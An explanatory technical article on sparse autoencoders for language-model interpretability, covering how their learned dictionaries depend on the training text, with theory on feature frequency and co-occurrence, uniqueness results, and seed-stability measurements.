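# How the features found by sparse autoencoders depend on the text used to train them

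## What is a learned dictionary, and where does its training text come in?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Training produces a dictionary, a long list of directions, many of which correspond to recognisable things such as apostrophes, legal citations or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers treat the dictionary as an inventory of the model's concepts. They also strengthen or suppress single entries to see how the model's output changes. To train the SAE, they record the model's activity as it processes a body of text, and using different text can produce a different dictionary.

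### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its result to it. Earlier layers pass information to later ones through the residual stream, which is the usual place to fit a dictionary. It has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

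There is little reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean something, because an engineer could rotate the residual stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with different coordinates. Directions are more promising to interpret. On this view, a feature (a property the model represents) corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present.

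A space of $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

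Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference is tolerable if features seldom occur together. Large models can fit far more features, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

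If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, finding those directions is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) write each activation as $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$, where the $g_j$ are the network's unknown features and most of the $a_j$ are zero. The task is to learn a dictionary that contains a close match for every $g_j$.

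### The autoencoder, step by step

Take an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, and choose a width $M$, the number of entries in the dictionary, usually much larger than $n$. The encoder computes $M$ scores and passes them through a function $\sigma$ that sets most of them to zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few scores that survive:

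$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower a loss with two parts, an error term and a penalty $S$ on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))\,\right]$$

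Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design uses a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the scores. Researchers usually fix each $d_i$ at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the scores and lengthening the directions. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to GPT-4. JumpReLU sets a score to zero if it falls below a threshold learned separately for each entry, and its penalty counts the nonzero scores.

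A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its score and its direction. It fires on a token when its score is above zero. Early papers called these units features, which assumes that they match the features the model is supposed to have. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large open collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, adopted "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the model's supposed feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term because researchers still have to show that latents match features. "Feature" itself has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

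The training text enters the mathematics only through $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of activations over which training averages the loss. Each activation counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so a concept that is rare in the text may end up without a latent.

### Two bodies of text

In an early and simple example of the whole procedure, Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia, with its weights frozen, on text from the Pile, a large public corpus. They saved the activations at one layer and fitted an SAE to between 5 and 50 million of these vectors, passing over them one to three times. A run took under an hour on a single graphics processor. Several of the resulting latents fired only on apostrophes, each in different contexts.

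The steps have stayed the same at much larger scale. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues recorded activations from the Gemma 2 models, discarded the tokens that mark the start, end or padding of a sequence, shuffled the rest in batches of about a million, and trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted dictionaries of up to 34 million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

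Two corpora are therefore involved. One is used to train the language model. The other is the text that researchers later run through the model to collect activations, and "training corpus" will mean only this second one. The two can be the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs for Pythia on the Pile, which was also used to train Pythia itself. But Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 mostly on text drawn from the pretraining distribution of its predecessor, Gemma 1. A researcher could also use only medical notes or only computer code, without changing the language model.

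A dictionary can still respond to kinds of input that are absent from its training corpus. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on text alone, yet its latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet evidently produces similar activations for the word and the image, so a latent learned from text responds to both.

### From photographs to activations

The method is older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field fitted 192 small patterns to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. Their loss function had the same two parts, a squared reconstruction error and a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. The learned patterns were short oriented edges at various positions and scales. They found this unsurprising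 because it "simply reflects the fact" that natural images contain such structures. When they used artificial images made of single pixels or striped gratings, the procedure learned pixels or gratings. Their follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes with more elements than the data have dimensions, which SAEs now take to an extreme.

So the dictionary described the images. Olshausen and Field also drew a conclusion about the brain, since the learned edges resemble the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) tested the prediction that the code depends on the input. They refitted sparse codes to images filtered so that horizontal lines dominated, and the new codes had an excess of horizontal units. Cats reared among stripes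 show the same excess in their visual cells.

Building on attempts by other groups in 2021 and earlier in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to language models and changed the dictionary's stated target to the features of the network. The inference from dictionary to network is less direct than the one for photographs, because an activation depends on both the model's weights and the text it has just processed, so a regularity in the activations may come from either.

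### How researchers score a dictionary

A dictionary's sparsity is measured by its L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range. In the dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 latents fired per token, out of as many as 34 million.

Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Two versions are in circulation. Gao and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues divide the squared error by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation, and explained variance is one minus that ratio. *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, uses the squared length of the activation as the divisor:

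$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

The choice matters when activations share a large common offset. Suppose their average squared length is 100, of which 60 comes from the offset, and the SAE leaves an error of 10. The SAE explains 90 per cent by the *Llama Scope* formula, but 75 per cent when measured against the average activation.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activation by its reconstruction, let the model carry on, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ for its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ for its loss with zeros in place, the score is

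$$\frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0 per cent and a perfect one scores 100. High scores are easy to get because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, and almost any SAE does better than that. Gao and colleagues report 98.2 per cent for their largest GPT-4 dictionary, but with that dictionary in place, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zeros as the baseline, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two conventions.

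A dictionary can score well even if its latents are uninformative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one latent at a time, by having an entry for every possible vector, and we would learn nothing from it. Also, when the test text resembles the training text, a high score is evidence of a good fit only to that kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues computed most of their scores on text from the same distribution as the training corpus, and *Llama Scope* likewise used 50 million held-out tokens of the same kind.

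### Matching two dictionaries

Researchers check whether two dictionaries contain the same latents by comparing the latents' directions, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

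Latents come in no particular order, which leaves the question of which to compare with which. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that pairs the items of two lists one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Here is an invented case with three latents in each dictionary:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
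| A3 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B3, and A3 with B2, for a total of 2.05. At a threshold of 0.7, A1 and A2 have matches but A3 does not, because it scores only 0.30 with B2. The two dictionaries therefore share two latents out of three. If each latent were instead matched to its nearest neighbour, with repeats allowed, A3 would pair with B1 at 0.74 and all three latents would have matches. Paulo and Belrose tried both rules on real dictionaries and found that the share of matched latents hardly changed.

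Their full criterion is stricter than it appears in the table. They run the pairing once on encoder vectors and once on decoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. Any other latent is an orphan. In one pair of dictionaries, a latent for adverbs of frequency such as "often" had a counterpart with a similarity of 0.97 and nearly the same description. A latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases was paired, at a similarity of 0.10, with one that fired on stray characters inside longer words. This orphan was still easy to interpret, so a missing match doesn't show that a latent is noise.

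Other groups use different thresholds and pairing rules, so percentages from different studies are rarely directly comparable. Shi and colleagues make this complaint about tests on artificial data, where one study averages the similarity of one-to-one pairs and another counts nearest neighbours with similarity above 0.8.

### What can differ between two dictionaries

Two dictionaries for the same layer may disagree because of any of the following:

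- the kind of text in the training corpus
- the amount of that text
- the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights and by itself changes some of the latents
- the width
- the version of the language model, for instance before or after its training as a chat assistant

Published collections seldom change only one training condition at a time. In Gemma Scope, the narrowest dictionaries, with about 16,400 latents, were trained on 4 billion tokens, and the widest, with about a million, on 16 billion. The dictionaries for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B were also trained on different text from the rest. However, the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

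## Why does the training text affect which features are found?

An SAE's loss is averaged over its training corpus, so the dictionary with the lowest loss can change with the text even when the language model stays the same. The text affects this dictionary mainly through how often each feature occurs and which features occur together.

### Frequency and limited width

Consider a feature with direction $g$ that occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, always at strength $s$, and is at right angles to all other features. If no latent represents it, the reconstruction has an extra squared error of $s^2$ each time the feature occurs, so leaving it out adds $p\,s^2$ to the average loss. A latent along $g$ with score $f$ cuts the error to $(s-f)^2$ but adds $\lambda f$ in L1 penalty. The best score is $f = s - \lambda/2$, and with that score the latent lowers the average loss by

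$$p\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With a small penalty this is close to $p\,s^2$. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ gets no latent at any width, because its best score is zero. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a general version of this cutoff. No extra latent can lower the loss once the remaining error on every activation has length at most $\lambda/2$.

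If the dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, the lowest loss comes from representing the features with the largest savings. Here is an invented case. A model has four features at right angles to one another, all of strength 1, and no token has more than one of them. A researcher trains a dictionary of two latents on each of two corpora:

| Feature | Share of tokens in corpus 1 | Share of tokens in corpus 2 |
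|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | 8% | 1% |
| Drug doses | 4% | 2% |
| Loops in computer code | 2% | 4% |
| Football scores | 1% | 8% |

This example ignores the penalty and the decoder's offset. On corpus 1, leaving out the four features adds 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 to the average error. The best two latents point along the directions for legal citations and drug doses, which leaves an average error of 0.03. Directions that blend features do no better, because two directions can remove at most the sum of the two largest errors. On corpus 2, the best two latents point along the directions for code loops and football scores, and the average error is again 0.03.

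Every latent in one dictionary is at right angles to every latent in the other, so feature matching would find no pairs. Yet both dictionaries come from the same model, which computes the same activation for any given sentence. Each dictionary looks good on its own corpus, where it explains 80 per cent of the squared length of the activations, but it explains only 20 per cent on the other corpus.

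Small changes to the example alter the result. Suppose apostrophes, as a fifth feature, occur on 10 per cent of tokens in both corpora. Each dictionary then has one latent for apostrophes and one for its most common topic, so the dictionaries have one of their two latents in common. With five latents each, both dictionaries could hold all five features and the difference would disappear. The result also depends on how strongly the model represents each feature. If it represents football scores at strength 3, leaving them out of the first dictionary adds $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$ to the error, more than the 0.08 for legal citations, so football scores get a latent despite being the rarest feature in the corpus.

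Rarity also slows learning. A latent's direction moves towards a feature only on tokens that contain it, so the average update shrinks in proportion to the feature's frequency. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove that a corrected update rule can give rare and common features the same local learning rate. They built the rule into a new kind of SAE and trained it on Gemma 2 2B. In a test of how well single latents detect known concepts, the new SAE matched Gemma Scope dictionaries after about 6 million training tokens, compared with their 8 billion. The new design also replaces the one-pass encoder with an iterative procedure, so faster learning of rare features may account for only part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that some gaps in existing dictionaries come from the training method and would shrink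 with a better one, even on the same text.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a small example of a rare concept missing from an SAE, using a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept showed them. The paper attributes this to the SAE having too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

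### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave it a prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest scores on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a human rater judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists in general would not count, but one for such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would barely qualify.

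Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and name tens of streets in many of them. But researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million latents. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

They then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text resembling the SAE's training corpus. These counts are rough, since searching for the element "lead" also finds the verb. Chemical elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and concepts became likely to have a latent at a similar frequency in all four categories.

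A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents, meaning those that still fire after training. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The training text would also have to grow, in proportion to the number of latents if each latent needs a fixed number of examples.

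This pattern would be expected if latents represent the most common concepts first. Under Zipf's law, which often holds in language, the $n$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them therefore has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues suggest this connection but call it speculative.

Their data are consistent with two explanations. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was probably rare in the other. The rare boroughs may have had no latents because they seldom occurred in the SAEs' training text. Or the model itself may represent them weakly because it was trained on little text about them, which would make $s$ small as well as $p$. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that changes the SAEs' training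 text but keeps the model the same.

A missing latent also adds less than $p\,s^2$ to the reconstruction error when other latents cover part of the concept. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. The calculation that assumes right angles therefore gives an upper limit for a concept with closely related latents in the dictionary.

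### Features that occur together

Suppose two features, $g_1$ and $g_2$, are at right angles, have strength 1 and occur on exactly the same tokens. The activation on those tokens is $g_1 + g_2$. A dictionary with one latent for each feature rebuilds it with two scores of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with a single latent along the diagonal does the same job with one score:

$$g_1 + g_2 = \sqrt{2}\;d, \qquad d = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

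The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the L1 penalty is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with the merged latent and 2 with separate latents. Merging also frees a place in the dictionary for something else. TopK has no L1 penalty, but merging still helps because the merged latent takes up one of the $k$ permitted scores instead of two.

A researcher could not detect the mistake from these activations, because the same vector is also the sum of many other pairs. The remedy is to train on different text. Suppose a model has one feature for Latin and another for legal maxims. If the only Latin in the corpus is legal maxims, and all the maxims are in Latin, the dictionary will have one latent for both features. Adding Latin poetry and some legal maxims in English would provide tokens where each feature occurs without the other.

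Even when two features sometimes occur separately, a sparse autoencoder may not learn just one latent for each. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, considers a dictionary of three latents for two common features and a rare one. The dictionary may have a latent for each common feature alone and a third for the two together, which leaves none for the rare feature. As an illustration, suppose all strengths are 1, $\lambda = 0.1$, and the common features occur together on 10 per cent of tokens. The combined latent lowers the average loss by about 0.0056, while a latent for the rare feature lowers it by about 0.9 times that feature's frequency. The combined latent therefore lowers the loss more unless the rare feature occurs on more than about 0.6 per cent of tokens, and most concepts are much rarer than that.

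In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on a model whose true features they knew. Each input had one feature from each of two pairs, like one of two colours and one of two shapes. They trained a small network to store the four features in two dimensions, and trained SAEs on its activations. The SAEs mostly learned combinations such as "green circle", and changing the learning rate and the penalty rarely helped. When three quarters of the inputs contained only a single feature, more of the SAEs learned individual features, but not reliably. This is an unusually hard case, because each combination occurs half as often as each of its parts. With many colours and shapes, any one combination would be rare, and Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to learn the individual features instead.

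Dorrell derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet on its training text, without assuming that the model has any true features. Two latents meet this condition, whatever the angle between them, if each still covers its full range of values while the other is off. They violate it if one fires only when the other does, as a "labrador" latent would alongside a "dog" latent, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. Dorrell checked an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on the web text used to train the SAE. He found no violations among about 14 million pairings of 3,700 of its more active latents.

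The condition is necessary but does not guarantee a good dictionary. It also applies to features that the dictionary omits. If a feature varies widely while each latent is off, an optimal dictionary can leave it in the reconstruction error indefinitely. If a feature occurs only when some latent is on, that latent's direction has to tilt towards it. A "dog" latent trained on text about labradors would therefore point partly towards the labrador feature.

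### When does the text allow only one dictionary?

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which data determine a dictionary uniquely. Hillar and Sommer assume that each data point is a sum of at most $k$ out of $m$ fixed directions. They also require that no two different such combinations produce the same vector, which they call the spark condition. Any other dictionary that exactly reconstructs enough of the data, using at most $k$ entries for each point, must then contain the same directions, with only their order and scale able to differ.

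The $k = 1$ case can be proved using $m$ data points, each lying along a different dictionary direction. Another dictionary that reconstructs these points can use only one entry per point, so it needs an entry along each of the $m$ directions. No entry can lie along two of them, because the two would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. The other dictionary therefore has the same $m$ directions in some order.

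For larger $k$, the theorem requires the data to include every combination of $k$ directions more than once. If the strengths are random, $k+1$ examples of each combination are enough. Four directions form six pairs, so 18 examples are enough for $k=2$. But an SAE could plausibly have 16,384 directions and use 50 at a time, which gives about $10^{146}$ combinations, more than any corpus could contain. Fewer examples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that the dictionary is unique for real text.

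More text of the same kind may not help either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes three requirements for recovering features: there must be enough data, the data must determine the features, and training must find them. Ten times as many Latin legal maxims, for example, would still not help an autoencoder separate Latin from law.

### The theory of atomic features

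Real dictionaries are incomplete and imperfect, and their training text covers only some of what a model can represent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what such a dictionary would recover if the model did have a true set of features. They postulate that there are $M$ fixed directions $a_1, \dots, a_M$, called atoms, such that for every input $x$ the model's representation is exactly

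$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

The strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ are positive for any input. $M$ can be far larger than the number of dimensions. The atoms, which are the columns of the matrix $A$, must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This is a stricter form of the spark condition.

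Their first theorem concerns dictionaries that rebuild every input exactly and whose entries are similarly distinct. If such a dictionary has $M$ entries and uses at most $K$ at a time, it has the same entries as the atomic dictionary, possibly in a different order. Every such dictionary uses at least $K$ entries on some input, and one with fewer than $M$ entries uses at least $2K$ on some input. Earlier uniqueness theorems, including Hillar and Sommer's, compared only dictionaries of equal size and sparsity.

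Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". On most days, the person can then use one word instead of two. But to mention a tree on its own, they need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", which makes the vocabulary no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk".

The first theorem requires a richness condition. For every set of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs that contain only those atoms, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can contain all the inputs. For two atoms, this means that no finite number of lines through the origin can contain all the pairs of strengths. If trees and sidewalks always occurred in equal strength, their pairs would all lie on one line and the condition would fail. No finite collection of texts can satisfy the condition when $K$ is 2 or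 more, because finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines. The theorem therefore describes the model's behaviour on an idealised, unlimited range of inputs.

### The recovery principle

The second theorem deals with training text and limited width. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in the corpus that contain atom $i$, and let a dictionary have $m$ latents, fewer than $M$. Add up the frequencies of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common:

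$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{\sigma(j)}$$

Here $\sigma$ lists the atoms from most to least common in that corpus. The theorem says that the dictionary recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

An atom is recovered when some latent has nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be, on $K$ and on how well behaved the data are, but not on $m$ or $M$. Peng and colleagues call this result the recovery principle.

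The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on the trained dictionary's loss. A dictionary made of the $m$ most common atoms misses only the rarer ones, so its loss is at most $K\,T(m)$. The theorem assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the best possible loss, so the trained dictionary's loss is also at most a constant times $T(m)$. If the trained dictionary failed to recover atom $i$, it would make a sizeable error on a fixed fraction of the inputs containing that atom, and its loss would be at least a constant times $p_i$. When $p_i$ is much larger than $T(m)$, this lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so the dictionary must have recovered atom $i$.

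This extends the frequency argument to atoms that need not be at right angles and dictionaries that only have to be close to optimal. Changing the text changes the frequencies, their order and the tail $T(m)$, and therefore which atoms pass the threshold. Atoms that are common enough in two corpora should appear in both dictionaries, as apostrophes did in the invented example.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose the frequency of the $i$th most common atom is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha$ above 1, the theorem guarantees a number of atoms that grows like $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, multiplied by an unknown constant. With $m = 16{,}384$ latents, $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ is 128 for $\alpha = 2$ and about 5 for $\alpha = 1.2$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the value in Zipf's law, the guaranteed number almost stops growing with width. In simulations with 4,096 known atoms in 512 dimensions, eight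 active at a time, Peng and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

### Conditions on the text and the sparsity

The recovery principle holds only for text that meets a regularity condition. For any two atoms $i$ and $j$, when $i$ is present, $j$ must be absent with at least some fixed probability $\rho$:

$$\Pr(j \text{ absent} \mid i \text{ present}) \ge \rho$$

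This excludes atoms that always occur together, such as Latin and legal maxims in the earlier example. It also excludes hierarchies, because "dog" is always present when "labrador" is. Peng and colleagues' third theorem covers parent atoms with two children each. It guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, but not that their directions are correct.

An atom that is present throughout the corpus breaks the condition with every other atom. A narrow corpus is likely to contain some atoms like this. In a corpus of only English medical notes, for example, the atoms for English and for medical writing might be active on every token. An SAE could absorb their average into the decoder's offset and have no latent for either.

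The condition also requires the strengths of the active atoms to be spread over the same range, from 0 to 1, without bunching too tightly anywhere, so the theorem ranks atoms by frequency alone. In a real model, some features may be much stronger than others, and a rare but strong feature can then take precedence over a more common one, as football scores did at strength 3.

The dictionary must also have the right sparsity. The theorem compares dictionaries that use at most $K$ latents at a time, where $K$ is the same as in the postulate, and nobody knows this number for a real model. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the effect of choosing the wrong number in BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents (L0) but lets the number vary from token to token. When L0 was too low, the SAEs mixed correlated features because this improved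 the reconstruction. When it was too high, they mixed features in other ways. The paper concludes that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. Its method for choosing L0 gives a value for a particular training distribution, so a setting that suits one corpus may be wrong for another. The simulations by Peng and colleagues suggest that $K$ doesn't have to be exactly right, although the latents' firing patterns were less accurate when it was much too low.

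The theory's largest assumption is that atoms exist. The theorems assume this, so their proofs, which Peng and colleagues wrote partly with AI and checked in the proof language Lean, cannot establish it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might doubt the premise because the conclusion is so strong. To support the premise empirically, they tested the theory's predictions about dictionaries of different widths and dictionaries trained on different corpora, and found many shared latents. They ran these tests on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and name the residual stream as a natural next case.

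The original SAE design also falls outside the second theorem. The theorem sets no penalty on using up to $K$ latents, so a dictionary does not improve its loss by using fewer. With an L1 penalty, every reduction lowers the penalty, and a merged latent for a frequent combination incurs a smaller one even when the dictionary already has a latent for each part. Dorrell shows that when latents are unlimited, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every data point. Making the dictionary wider under an L1 penalty therefore does not remove the influence of the text, because the extra latents go to the combinations that the corpus happens to contain.

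## How much do features vary when the kind of text stays the same?

The arguments about frequency and co-occurrence concern the dictionary with the lowest loss on a given text, but training may not reach that dictionary. An SAE starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, so two runs on identical text can end with different latents. A researcher who changes the training corpus and finds different latents therefore has to know how many would have differed anyway. The researcher can estimate this from a seed baseline, the share of latents that match between dictionaries trained on the same text from different random seeds.

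### Same text, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries that differed only in their starting weights. They worked mainly on feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. With 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent matched between two seeds. With about 33,000 latents on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, 42 per cent matched. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, their research group, reports 53 per cent for what appears to be the same set-up, so the baseline is uncertain by about ten points.

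The similarities of the paired latents cluster around two values. In the EleutherAI post, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder vectors, and 0.33 for those that had different partners. The threshold of 0.7 is based on this pattern, because it excludes over 99 per cent of the latents whose two partners differ.

Training more dictionaries reduces the number of unmatched latents only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, and on average about 35 per cent of the latents in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The curve that best fits their counts levels off above zero, so some latents would probably remain unique to one dictionary even if many more were trained.

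Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens of web text in the same order each time. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the dictionaries were narrower, came from a different part of a different model, and were compared only by decoder direction.

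Rare latents tend to be less stable. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. Rare features may give training a weaker signal, but frequency explains only part of the difference in stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run on Pythia-70M which latents would recur with other seeds. Frequency alone ranked a recurring latent above a non-recurring one 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary did so 82 per cent of the time. Latents in crowded regions, where this similarity is high, recurred more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They suggest that crowded regions contain important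 concepts that sparse autoencoders learn in every run.

### What changes the baseline?

The design of the SAE has a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs at the same layer of GPT-2:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
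| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty learn much more consistent features across training runs than TopK dictionaries do, but they reconstruct the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, and they cite earlier work in which over 90 per cent of latents matched between small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2.

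Letting more latents fire per token makes TopK dictionaries less repeatable. In an extreme case reported by Lim and colleagues, the share of latents with a match in both of the other seeds fell from 64 per cent with 64 active latents per token to 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. With 256 active latents, 69 per cent of the dictionary's latents never fired, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent recurred.

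Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less, but Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results. When they widened the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 8 to 5 per cent at layer 7 of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The share also varied by layer. In GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents, it was 22 per cent at layer 4 and 3 per cent at layer 10. A baseline from one layer or width is therefore a poor substitute for one measured under the experiment's own conditions.

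Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main design on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell with longer training at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

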